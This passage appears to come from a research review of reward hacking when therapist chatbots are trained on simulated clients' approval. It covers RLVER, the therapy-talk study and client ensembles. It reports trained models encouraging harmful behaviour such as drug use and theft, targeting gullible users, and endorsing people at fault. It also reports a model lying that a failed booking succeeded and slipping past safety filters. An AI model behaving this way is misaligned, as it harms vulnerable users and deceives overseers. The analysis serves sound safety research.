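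Zhang and colleagues ran a more convincing check with people. They showed four annotators 100 moments from conversations and asked whether the client's emotion should go up or down. The annotators agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time, so the simulator predicts the direction of a change about as well as a person does. The annotators didn't judge the size of the change, which also affects the reward, and they didn't see replies from a model trained to raise the score.

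In another check in the same paper, four language models each played the client and ranked the same ten chatbots. Every pair of rankings had a correlation of at least 0.84, so the scores do not depend heavily on the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But none of the ten chatbots had been trained against the simulated clients. Such training pushes a therapist model toward any replies that its client model scores unusually high, and agreement between rankings of ordinary chatbots can't rule out that such replies exist.

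Varying the clients helps against a trick that works on only one kind of client. A model that praises everyone, for example, should score lower with clients who want their problem analysed. But the RLVER paper reports in an appendix that the default client may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply doesn't address its goal, so such encouragement can raise the score with many of the 500 clients, whatever they say they want. The paper also notes that models trained without a plan drifted towards safe, generic replies such as "You're not alone", yet these models still reached scores of 61.7 and 68.3.

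The figures on empathy are hard to interpret because the category is so broad. Wang, Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to count "deep empathy", and its frequency rose roughly eightfold in the best version. Their definition includes agreeing with the client's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life. A chatbot has no personal experiences to recount, so some of the measured empathy may be agreement or invented stories. They also judged each strategy by how much it raised the emotion score, which is also the reward. The length of the replies rules out padding as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out flattery, since flattering replies can be short.

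RLVER also had a language model rate the conversations separately for qualities such as insight and useful suggestions, and every trained version improved on the original. These ratings were not the reward, so it is reasonable to believe that the model became a better conversation partner in some respects, but the results don't separate that improvement from skill at pleasing the client.

Results with a stricter client, the obvious remedy, are hard to interpret. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a client that never revealed its hidden intention and responded well only to replies that addressed it. This client reacted positively to 33.1% of a standard set of replies, compared with 52.4% for the default client. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with the stricter client. Some of that fall may reflect the loss of rewards for general encouragement, but a stricter client would lower most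 models' scores, and the paper gives no score for the untrained model for comparison.

Training on the stricter client produced worse results. The resulting model scored 66.4 with the default client and only 44.7 with the strict one it had trained on. As the paper also suggests, this is probably because a weak model rarely pleased the strict client and so had few successes to learn from. Starting with the easier client might give the model enough successes, and making the client stricter as the model improves might prevent the bad habits that an easily pleased client can teach, though RLVER did not test this.

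### The client's own rating or a judge's

Since the client both responds to the therapist model and scores it, a developer might prefer a separate judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring by the simulated user with scoring by a separate judge on general assistant tasks, such as help with building a browser extension. Before each message, the simulated user wrote a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers fine-tuned this user on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, using ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from what people wrote next.

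They then trained copies of a small assistant. In some runs the reward was the simulated user's own rating, and in others it was the rating of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model acting as judge. The test was 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist of requirements for a good answer. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the requirements.

| Simulated user | Own rating as reward | Judge's rating as reward |
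|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 41.44% | 41.08% |
| Prompted only | 40.52% | 39.79% |

The user's own rating worked at least as well as the judge's and needed less than half the computing power. The differences between the columns are too small to show that it worked better, so the better-supported conclusion is that removing the judge did no measurable harm. With the fine-tuned user, the 0.36-point gap is smaller than the variation between repeated samples from the same trained assistant.

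This was true even though the simulated user's ratings matched people's only moderately. On a separate set of 909 conversations that people had rated, the fine-tuned user's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.38, and the prompted user's at 0.24. A noisy reward can still improve an assistant when most of the noise is unrelated to quality.

The result probably doesn't apply well to therapy. Someone who wants a working browser extension is usually annoyed when it doesn't work, so their satisfaction reflects whether the assistant succeeded. In the ChatGPT conversations, people criticised the assistant in 14% of the labelled turns and praised it in only 1%, and a simulated user trained on those conversations learned to notice faults. A therapy client may be grateful for a comforting reply that doesn't help with the problem, and may resent a good question.

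A judge that reads the client's lines won't necessarily fix this. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that RLVER-style training still made a model side more often with people at fault when the emotion score was replaced with a judge that couldn't see the users' hidden wishes. The judge could still see how pleased the users were. Changing who gives the rating may therefore help less than changing what is rated or when the developer asks for the rating.

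### Asking again after a setback

RLVER bases its reward on the last moment of the conversation, and ClientCAST gives its questionnaires immediately after the conversation ends, so neither measures whether a change lasts through the client's next bad day.

In an invented example, Abe believes that if he asks for help, people will see how incompetent he is, and he rates this belief at 80. In one conversation, the therapist model assures him that he is very capable and that nobody would think that, and his rating drops to 30. In another, it asks what happened when he last asked someone for help and what he thinks of friends who ask him, and his rating drops to 55.

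In both versions, the developer then has Abe show his son the résumé, and his son points out three mistakes. When asked to rate the belief again, the Abe who was reassured gives it 78, because he had been told this wouldn't happen. The Abe who answered questions gives it 57, because he had already thought of people who needed help and were not incompetent.

| | Start | End of conversation | After the setback | Immediate fall | Lasting fall |
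|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 80 | 30 | 78 | 50 | 2 |
| Guided questioning | 80 | 55 | 57 | 25 | 23 |

If the reward is the immediate fall, reassurance earns 50 and questioning 25, and training makes reassurance more likely. If the reward is the lasting fall, questioning earns 23 and reassurance 2, and training goes the other way. Averaging the two doesn't solve the problem, because reassurance would still win by 26 to 24. With a weight of $w$ on the later rating, questioning wins only when

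$$25(1-w) + 23w > 50(1-w) + 2w,$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 0.54. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but a large immediate effect can easily outweigh a modest reward for lasting change. It is safer to leave the immediate rating out of the reward and use it only to monitor training.

The setback should be the same for every conversation in a group. If it raises Abe's distress by ten points whatever the therapist model did, those ten points cancel when the trainer subtracts the group's average. The setbacks should vary across groups, and the therapist model should not see them in advance. Otherwise the model could learn to warn every client about the one event in the test, or to give them a sentence to repeat when they are questioned.

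Getting a simulated client to forget or relapse like a person is a harder problem. A language model has no memory of the conversation except the text in its prompt. If the prompt contains the whole transcript, the client may repeat its last rating for consistency, which would make the effect of reassurance seem to last. If it contains a summary, whoever writes the summary decides what Abe remembers. The later rating is therefore only as good as the simulation of how beliefs return, and developers would need to compare that simulation with follow-up data from real clients before relying on it.

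### How much of a higher score is real

A simple model makes it possible to work out when a flawed report still helps. Suppose that each conversation has a therapeutic value $v$, which nobody can observe directly, and that the client's report adds an error $e$:

$$r = v + e.$$

The error covers everything that changes the report without changing the value, including chance and the simulator's weakness for flattery. Suppose also that $v$ and $e$ vary between conversations according to a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ and correlation $\rho$. When a trainer favours conversations with a higher reward, the expected change in value for each extra point of reward is

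$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)} = \frac{\sigma_v^2 + \rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_e}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_e}.$$

The rest of the point, $1-\beta$, is error. Take $\sigma_v = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 2$, so that the error varies twice as much as the value, and suppose first that they are unrelated. Then $\beta = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$. A conversation that scores five points above average is, on average, one point better as therapy, and the other four points are error. Picking the best of four conversations would raise the reward by about 2.3 points and the value by about 0.46, compared with 1.03 for a report with no error.

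A developer who sees only the reward would think the training had worked five times as well as it did. This is misleading but not harmful, and roughly the same thing may happen when an assistant learns from a simulated user's noisy ratings.

The outcome is worse when the error is largest for the poorest conversations. The top of the fraction, $\sigma_v^2 + \rho\,\sigma_v\sigma_e$, becomes negative when

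$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_e},$$

which is −0.5 with these numbers. At a correlation of −0.75, $\beta$ is −0.25, so each extra point of reward comes with a quarter of a point less therapeutic value. The reward curve still rises.

Abe's two conversations follow this pattern. If the lasting fall is the true value and the immediate fall is the reward, reassurance has a value of 2 and an error of 48, while questioning has a value of 23 and an error of 2. Two conversations are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they show how value and error could be negatively correlated. A reply that tells the client what to think may do little good and also make the client's report unusually misleading.

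The limit also changes during training. Once the therapist model has learned the basics, its conversations may differ less in real quality, so $\sigma_v$ shrinks. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 while $\sigma_e$ stays at 2, a correlation below −0.25 makes further training harmful. The model may also start using new phrasings that the simulator overrates, which increases $\sigma_e$. A reward that worked well at first can therefore become harmful even if the client stays the same.

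Asking the client the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces chance error. Four independent answers would halve its standard deviation. But if the client overrates reassurance every time, the average will too. In this model, a reward can't lower the therapy's value as long as the error has a smaller standard deviation than the value, since the correlation between the two can't be below −1. Nobody has measured either standard deviation for a simulated therapy client, and doing so would require a measure of the conversations' quality that doesn't come from the client.

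## What therapist models learn when the client's approval is the reward

In two sets of experiments, researchers rewarded a model with a simulated person's approval and then looked for exploitation. In the first, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes, and learned which people to encourage. In the second, the model became more likely to take everyone's side. The simulated people had personalities and problems but no CBT cognitive model, so the results only partly apply to CBT clients.

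### The therapy-talk experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings in four settings. One setting, therapy-talk, imitated a therapy app. Each user had one of 12 problems, including gambling, smoking, overspending, theft and violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 openings, each with notes on the user's history, thought patterns and character, and then a message from the user. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read the opening and wrote one reply, which ended the conversation.

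The same language model then took the user's role and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward was 7.4. Training went in rounds:

1. The chatbot answered a new sample of openings once each. The standard setting was 160 openings per environment.
2. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth and the worst-rated sixteenth, which is ten replies of each kind out of 160.
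3. They treated the best as thumbs up and the worst as thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, then made replies like the best more likely and replies like the worst less likely.
4. The updated chatbot answered the next sample, and so on until the ratings stopped rising.

At first every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win a good rating. The chatbot had been through safety training, and its early advice was almost entirely sensible. Within a few rounds it was encouraging the behavior people wanted help with, and it became more extreme as training continued. It also stopped mentioning the consequences. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wrote that she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan,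 and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Transcripts like this are easy to recognise because the reply adopts the client's excuse, praises the client for the plan and doesn't mention any downside. Milder cases are harder to recognise. When the problem was overeating or overspending, the language model used to measure harm didn't count encouragement as harmful unless its input also showed that the user was gullible. A reviewer who reads the conversation without the client's profile could make the same mistake.

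### Finding the few who can be exploited

Not all real clients want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues next mixed two kinds of user. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The notes on the others implied that they were independent, and these users gave high ratings to replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

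A chatbot trained with 10% gameable users gave different advice to the same client when a detail in his notes changed. The client, a restaurant owner, has been off methamphetamine for three days, is exhausted, and asks whether a small amount would get him through the week. When his notes said that he treats the therapist's words as absolute truth, the chatbot told him to take the drug. When they said that he is willing to examine how his addiction affects his family, it helped him look for other ways to stay alert.

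A transcript with a gameable client and one with any other client each look consistent on their own, so reviewers need to compare the two to recognise targeting. Reading a random sample is a poor substitute, because if 2% of clients are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable client.

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their notes didn't call them "gullible". Williams and colleagues tried other cues with a population that was half gameable. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the word "gullible". They suggest that calling someone gullible may initially make a safety-trained model more careful. When the openings were identical and the chatbot could learn a user's type only from the conversation, 75%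 of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the other users. Deleting the trait descriptions would therefore not have prevented targeting, and when the chatbot misjudged users, it harmed people who had never rewarded the behaviour.

A model can give a caring rationale for harmful advice, so reviewers can't treat the rationale as evidence that the advice is sound. Williams and colleagues told a trained chatbot to write out its motives before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes included a warning that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. Reasoning led the chatbot to advise against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. More typically, it concluded that the doctors were wrong. The researchers had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning,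 so the distortion was a side effect of rewarding its replies.

Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, so the result was not specific to Llama. The experiments provide little evidence about long conversations. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm did not increase much beyond the level in one- or two-turn conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

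### What safety data and filters achieved

The first remedy was to mix examples of safe and unsafe replies into every round of training. These examples did not reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. This is probably because the chatbot learned from them how to behave in general, but still learned from the ratings how to behave with gameable users.

The second safeguard was a filter, with GPT-4o-mini reading each conversation and removing harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best and none eliminated the problem.

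In therapy-talk, the filter detected the harm but failed to prevent it. The conversations it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot trained on them still learned to produce conversations that the filter would have rejected. Suppose a client wants to buy a handbag that costs more than a month's rent. "Everyone deserves a treat sometimes" passes the filter and gets a higher rating than "what did you promise your partner?" Training on many such pairs teaches the model that indulgent replies get higher ratings, and it can become more indulgent than any of its training examples. Removing only the worst replies doesn't prevent this, because the more indulgent of the remaining replies still get higher ratings.

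The filter backfired in a different setting, where a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so without a filter the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this steering, even though its instructions described hiding errors as deception. The same could happen in therapy, though no one has shown this, if a filter catches a therapist model that openly encourages a client to drink but misses one that never brings up the client's drinking again.

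Standard tests did not reveal the damage. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. Training on gameable users often left scores on these tests, and on a test of toxic language, unchanged. With 2% gameable users, the therapy-talk chatbot scored the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the chatbot safer with gameable users. None of these tests includes the situation the chatbot had learned to exploit, in which a dependent person asks permission to do something harmful.

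A language model could identify the harmful therapy-talk replies when it was given conversations like those used in training. Mainly the developer can run this check, because they know what the training clients were like.

### How much the rating prompt decided

The obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the experiment, since a chatbot rewarded for affirming overspending will learn to affirm it. The simulated rater's prompt stated that a gameable overspender "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and that the other kind wanted the chatbot to tell them not to overspend.

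Williams and colleagues accept that their users are not representative, but say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it would be. Since 2% was enough, their argument only requires that a few people reward bad advice. They expect this because people like agreement, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. They also cite a separate study in which models trained on people's judgments learned to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

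The reply succeeds on the narrower claim, because the prompt ensured only that affirmation would earn a high rating. It did not ensure that a safety-trained model would discover this by chance within a few rounds, confine the behaviour to a small minority, or pass the usual tests. But the experiment can't show how often a simulated therapy client would reward affirmation without such a prompt. Abe's cognitive model includes the belief that he is incompetent, but no instruction to rate flattery highly. If he rewards flattery anyway, the cause is over-compliance, which therapy-talk did not study.

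### When the model can't see who wants approval

In therapy-talk, the notes usually revealed the users' type, but most simulated clients keep their wishes private. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, published in November 2026, tests what a model learns when it can't see those wishes. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RLVER's clients, whose final emotion score is the reward. They varied only the share of clients who privately want validation, using 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. The 24.6% is the share in RLVER's own mix, and it matches the share of clients who want praise or want to hear that they are not at fault. Qwen3.6 played the clients. Each run had 100 steps, with 32 clients per step and four conversations per client, for a total of 12,800 conversations.

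To measure the effect, the researchers used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had found half of the posters at fault. The trained model wrote one reply to each post, and a judge counted the reply as endorsing the poster if it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and where they agreed, the two main judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

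The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seeking clients, this rate was 34% to 36%. For every ten percentage points of validation-seeking clients in the training mix, it rose by 3.1 points by one judge's ratings and 4.4 by the other's.

A rise like this could mean that the model had lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or that it could still tell but had become readier to take the poster's side. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of posters not at fault whom the model endorses, $F$ the share of posters at fault whom it endorses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

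$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The first quantity, $d'$, measures how differently the model treats the two groups. The second, $c$, is the threshold for endorsement, so a lower value means the model endorses more readily. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. Applying those changes to the untrained model's rates gives roughly the following rates.

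| | Endorsed, not at fault | Endorsed, at fault | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Half the clients seek validation (calculated) | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |

The model still distinguished the groups at least as well as before, but it endorsed about half of the people at fault. Teaching it to recognise fault would not fix the problem, because it had not lost that ability.

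Asking for honesty hardly helped. When posters at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who made no request, a difference within the margin of error. This is probably the paper's most worrying result for therapy clients, because someone who asks to be challenged would still get too much agreement. The size of the effect depends on the judge. Among posters who asked for honesty, endorsement rose by 3.4 and 4.1 points for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers according to the two main judges, but by only 1.1 points according to a third, more lenient judge.

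### Why hidden wishes affect everyone

A short calculation explains why visibility matters so much. Suppose that endorsing a client instead of challenging them raises the reward by $g$ if the client seeks validation and lowers it by $l$ if the client does not. If the model's evidence makes the probability of a validation-seeker $p$, endorsement pays on average when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

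If the gain were 30 points and the loss 5 (both invented figures), the threshold would be one in seven. When the model can tell the client's type from notes, $p$ is close to 1 for some clients and close to 0 for the rest, and the model earns the most reward by endorsing only the validation-seekers, however rare they are. If it has no information about type, $p$ is close to the population share for every client. At RLVER's share of 24.6%, endorsing everyone would raise the average reward. In practice, the model's behavior changes gradually around the threshold because gains and losses differ between conversations.

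The loss $l$ may also be small in practice. Among clients who wanted to reflect or have their problem analysed, endorsement rose from 71% to 92% during training. Zhang and colleagues observe that the model rarely tried challenging a client in any of the four conversations in a group. Training therefore provided little evidence of whether a challenge would have done better.

The researchers then let the model see each client's wish during training, and it began to target clients who said they wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault clients who had other goals less often than the untrained model did. Neither version tied its endorsement more closely to the facts. Showing the model what clients want therefore shifts the harm to those who want validation but doesn't remove it.

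The model did not learn to target clients when an arbitrary tag with no verbal meaning marked their type. This appears to conflict with the favourite-colour result in therapy-talk, but Zhang and colleagues tried the tag in only one run. They regard that run as inconclusive because its rewards developed differently from those in the other runs.

Several checks support the conclusion that the mix of clients caused the rise. Models trained with more validation-seekers also changed more overall, but the effect remained when the researchers compared models that had changed by the same amount from the starting point. It also remained when they replaced the emotion score with a judge that couldn't see the clients' wishes. With the judge, going from no validation-seekers to 50% raised endorsement of people at fault who had asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score,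 though the judge's ratings correlated with that score at 0.76. When the researchers penalised endorsement of clients who wanted reflection or analysis, endorsement fell in one run and rose in another.

This kind of exploitation is almost impossible to recognise in a single transcript, because taking the client's side is often right. A reviewer has to compare how often models take the client's side across many conversations in which someone has already established who was at fault. Tests of warmth and sycophancy did not detect it. Warmth scores did not rise, because the test also counted kind replies that named the poster's fault. The Qwen models' sycophancy scores stayed within about four points of the original, while their endorsement of people at fault rose by 6 to 25 points.

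Publicly released models show a similar but less consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared six models trained for empathy with the models they started from. Five of the six more often endorsed people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The largest change was in Kardia-R1, whose endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. But the researchers had predicted that two specific models would show the effect, and only one clearly did. The models also differ in training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

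The controlled experiment is also limited because it tested single replies to written posts, while the training conversations had many turns. A therapist model that works out a client's wishes over ten turns might start out generally agreeable and move towards targeting those wishes, as the chatbot partly did when therapy-talk's openings were identical. The experiment couldn't detect such a shift. RLVER's developers also wrote the clients' wishes into the prompts, so the objection to therapy-talk applies here, though less strongly, because they were trying to build a good supporter rather than demonstrate manipulation.

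### Better scores with difficult users

One audit seems to show the opposite. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's models in 480 conversations, under eight conditions, with simulated users who gaslight, escalate or press for unconditional validation. RLVER's model trained with PPO and a written plan had an average final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often.

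The audit also measured whether the model tracked the user's emotional state. The trained and untrained models did not differ significantly on this measure. Training had made the model better at improving the score, but not observably better at following how the user felt. S K and colleagues limit this conclusion to their family of simulators and don't treat it as evidence about the model's inner understanding or readiness for clinical use.

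The high final score is hard to interpret for the same reason. The simulated user gives the score, and a user who presses for validation may feel better after getting it. The benchmark penalises formulaic replies, but a reply can be specific to the person and still wrongly take their side. Zhang and colleagues tested the version of RLVER's PPO model that uses a plan, and it endorsed people who were at fault more often than its base model did. A model can therefore cope better with difficult users and also agree too readily.

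Taking the client's side doesn't always raise the client's score, even in simulation. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which RLVER endorsed a user's hostile account of a conflict, and the user's emotion score fell to 10. The score ended at 45 with the untrained model and at 98 with the paper's own model. One case chosen to illustrate a competing method is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that a model can keep agreeing with clients even where agreement doesn't increase the reward.

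### Observed and expected behaviours

The table sorts the behaviours by whether researchers have observed them in a model whose reward was a simulated person's approval.

| Behaviour | What a reviewer would see | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved validation | The reply takes the client's side and names no fault, cost or alternative | Observed in therapy-talk and with RLVER's clients |
| Targeting | Clients with the same problem get opposite advice because their traits or stated wishes differ | Observed when the model can identify the client's type |
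| Leaving out consequences | The client mentions a risk and the reply ignores it | Observed in therapy-talk |
| Generic comfort | The reply would suit almost any client | Observed in RLVER models trained without a plan |
| Reassurance that lowers a belief rating | The therapist declares the belief false, and the rating drops although the client has considered no evidence | Expected |
| Leading the client to declare progress | The therapist announces an insight and the client repeats it in the same words | Expected; a related habit appeared under another reward |
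| Steering away from painful subjects | The therapist changes the subject when the client becomes upset, and the client's mood recovers | Expected |

Generic comfort also appeared when a judge gave the reward. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trained a model for medical consultations, describes a daily review during training of about 50 high-scoring conversations, where exploitation should be easiest to find. Early reviews showed the model repeating empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. The paper describes these instances as minor.

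*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the closest observation to a forced declaration of progress. A counselling model trained with a preference reward model told clients what they had realised before they had agreed to it. Using the client's own report as the reward could reinforce this habit more strongly, because an over-compliant client would accept the insight and then report feeling better. In a transcript, the insight is Abe's own if he says that his son might not mind helping and the therapist reflects it back, but not if the therapist says it first and Abe replies "you're right, I see that now".

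A reply can also validate a client's belief without openly agreeing with it. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) describes replies that sound empathetic but reinforce avoidance, hopeless predictions or the harsh labels clients give themselves. Suppose Abe says he can't show his son the résumé because his son would lose respect for him. "It makes sense that you want to protect yourself from that" is kind, but it treats the loss of respect as a fact and supports his decision not to show it. The paper warns that AI evaluators often take warmth as a sign of safety, so a reviewer should check which of the client's beliefs the reply leaves unchallenged.

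How far this could go with vulnerable people is less certain. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, predicts that models rewarded for affirmation will echo users' beliefs and encourage risky actions. It cites reports of people whose delusions deepened while a chatbot kept agreeing with them. These reports make the danger more credible but don't show that rewarding approval caused the chatbots' behaviour.

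### No direct test with a CBT client

No published experiment appears to show a therapist model learning to exploit a simulated client that follows a CBT cognitive model when the client's reports are the reward. The claim that this would happen is based on therapy-talk, RLVER's clients and what is known about over-compliance.

STREAMS and a system by Huang and colleagues come close to testing what a therapist model learns when the client's approval is the reward. STREAMS took part of its reward from the emotion scores of simulated clients with cognitive models, but it did not check for exploitation, and the part that was trained chose the therapist's strategies, not its wording. Huang and colleagues used Patient-Ψ's cognitive models, but their reward came from a judge that scored the transcript.

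*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the third system. A simulated help-seeker expresses distorted thinking, such as expecting the worst, and the model in training picks a CBT strategy. Part of the reward depends on how far the help-seeker's distortions shrink, which is close to rewarding a fall in belief. But a separate evaluator measures the change, and fixed rules add points when the strategy suits the distortion and the level of risk. As in STREAMS, the model picks from a list during reinforcement learning, so it can't discover a sentence that makes the help-seeker give in.

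Unlike therapy-talk, these designs all restrict what the model can write or how far the person it is talking to decides the reward. This makes them safer to train, but it also means that the lack of reported exploitation in them is not evidence that a CBT client would resist it.

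## Training against several different client models at once

A client ensemble is a set of different simulated clients whose scores a developer combines into one reward during training. A trick that works on one client may fail on another, and so raise the combined reward less than it would raise the reward from the first client alone. How much less depends on how the developer combines the scores and on whether the clients share weaknesses.

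### Three ways to combine scores

In an invented example, three client models play Abe and score two ways of responding to his belief that he should manage on his own. Clients A and B are easily reassured, but client C is not.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket reassurance | 90 | 85 | 20 | 65 | 20 | 33 |
| Guided questioning | 60 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 58 | 58 |

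The mean prefers reassurance, because two very high scores make up for C's low one. The minimum counts only the least impressed client, so it prefers questioning. The last rule lowers the mean when clients disagree. If $\bar r$ is the mean of the clients' scores and $s$ their standard deviation, the reward is

$$R = \bar r - k\,s .$$

With $k=1$, questioning wins by about 58 to 33. In this example any $k$ above about 0.17 would be enough.

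Now suppose that client C is also easily reassured and gives reassurance a score of 88 instead of 20. Reassurance then wins by 88 to 60 on the mean, 85 to 58 on the minimum, and 86 to 58 on the mean minus one standard deviation. No rule for combining the scores can correct an error that every client makes, and the scores look more trustworthy than before because the clients now agree.

The rules also need scores on a common scale. If one client gives every conversation 20 extra points, its score will rarely be the lowest, however good its judgment is. Developers can check for this by having all the clients rate the same set of conversations before training.

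Getting several scores for one conversation takes care, because each client model would reply differently and produce a different conversation. One option is for client model A to play Abe in the conversation, and for B and C to then rate the transcript as Abe too. This guards against errors in A's ratings but not against unrealistic replies from A. Another option is to draw one client model at random for each group of conversations. This amounts to using the mean score, since the therapist model gets the most reward by doing well on average. Every conversation in a group should then use the same client model, because otherwise a conversation could get a positive advantage just because its client tends to give high ratings.

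### Which clients make different mistakes

Developers can vary a simulated client in at least six ways. The table's last column is partly inference, because nobody appears to have measured how much the errors of different simulated therapy clients overlap.

| What varies | What changes | Would the errors differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying language model | The habits the client starts with | Partly, though leading models share many errors |
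| Rule that updates beliefs | Which replies move the score | Probably, if the rules come from different evidence |
| Cognitive model | The client's history and beliefs | Only for tricks aimed at a particular belief |
| Resistance | When and how the client objects | Partly, since the same reassurance may end every objection |
| Culture and speech style | Wording, and what counts as respectful | Unknown, and probably little if only the wording changes |
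| Sampling temperature | How random the client's wording is | Little, because the client's preferences stay the same |

Many of these variations still use the same language model to judge what feels helpful. For example, one model played all 500 of RLVER's profiles, so general encouragement could work on many of them. Changing the temperature has the same limitation. *LOGIGEN* calls it only an initial step and recommends using different underlying models, varied personas and users who behave imperfectly.

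Personas help somewhat, but less than human data does. When Suh and colleagues added personas to the role-playing user, the share of benchmark requirements that the trained assistant met rose from 53.6% to 57.7%. The share was 61.5% with the single user fine-tuned on human data. Training against one client based on human data may therefore work better than training against several varied clients created without it.

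Developers can generate personas automatically. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) prompts a language model to generate a whole set of plausible people at once, place each on several axes of behaviour, and make the set as diverse as possible. However, *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which hand-written instructions to behave in a certain way produced exaggerated behaviour that depended on the underlying model. A client told to be guarded may become a caricature, and the therapist model may learn to handle the caricature.

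No published experiment appears to test whether varying a client's culture prevents exploitation. One result suggests that changing the language alone would do little to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on Chinese conversations and tested them on English posts, and the tendency to side with people at fault carried over.

Using different underlying models for the simulated clients diversifies their errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. They also overlapped more between accurate models, even after controlling for those similarities, so an ensemble of the three best models may be less varied than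 it looks.

A short calculation gives an idea of the cost. If $n$ clients each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of their mean has standard deviation

$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}} .$$

Averaging over three clients with unrelated errors would reduce the error to 58% of one client's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If simulated clients' errors were correlated at 0.77, three clients would reduce the error only to 92%, and adding more could never bring it below 88%. In the earlier model of a noisy reward, where each extra point of reward brought 0.2 points of therapeutic value, three unrelated clients would raise that figure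 to 0.43, but three clients correlated at 0.77 would raise it only to 0.23. Forecasting errors may be more correlated than clients' errors, because some events surprise every forecaster.

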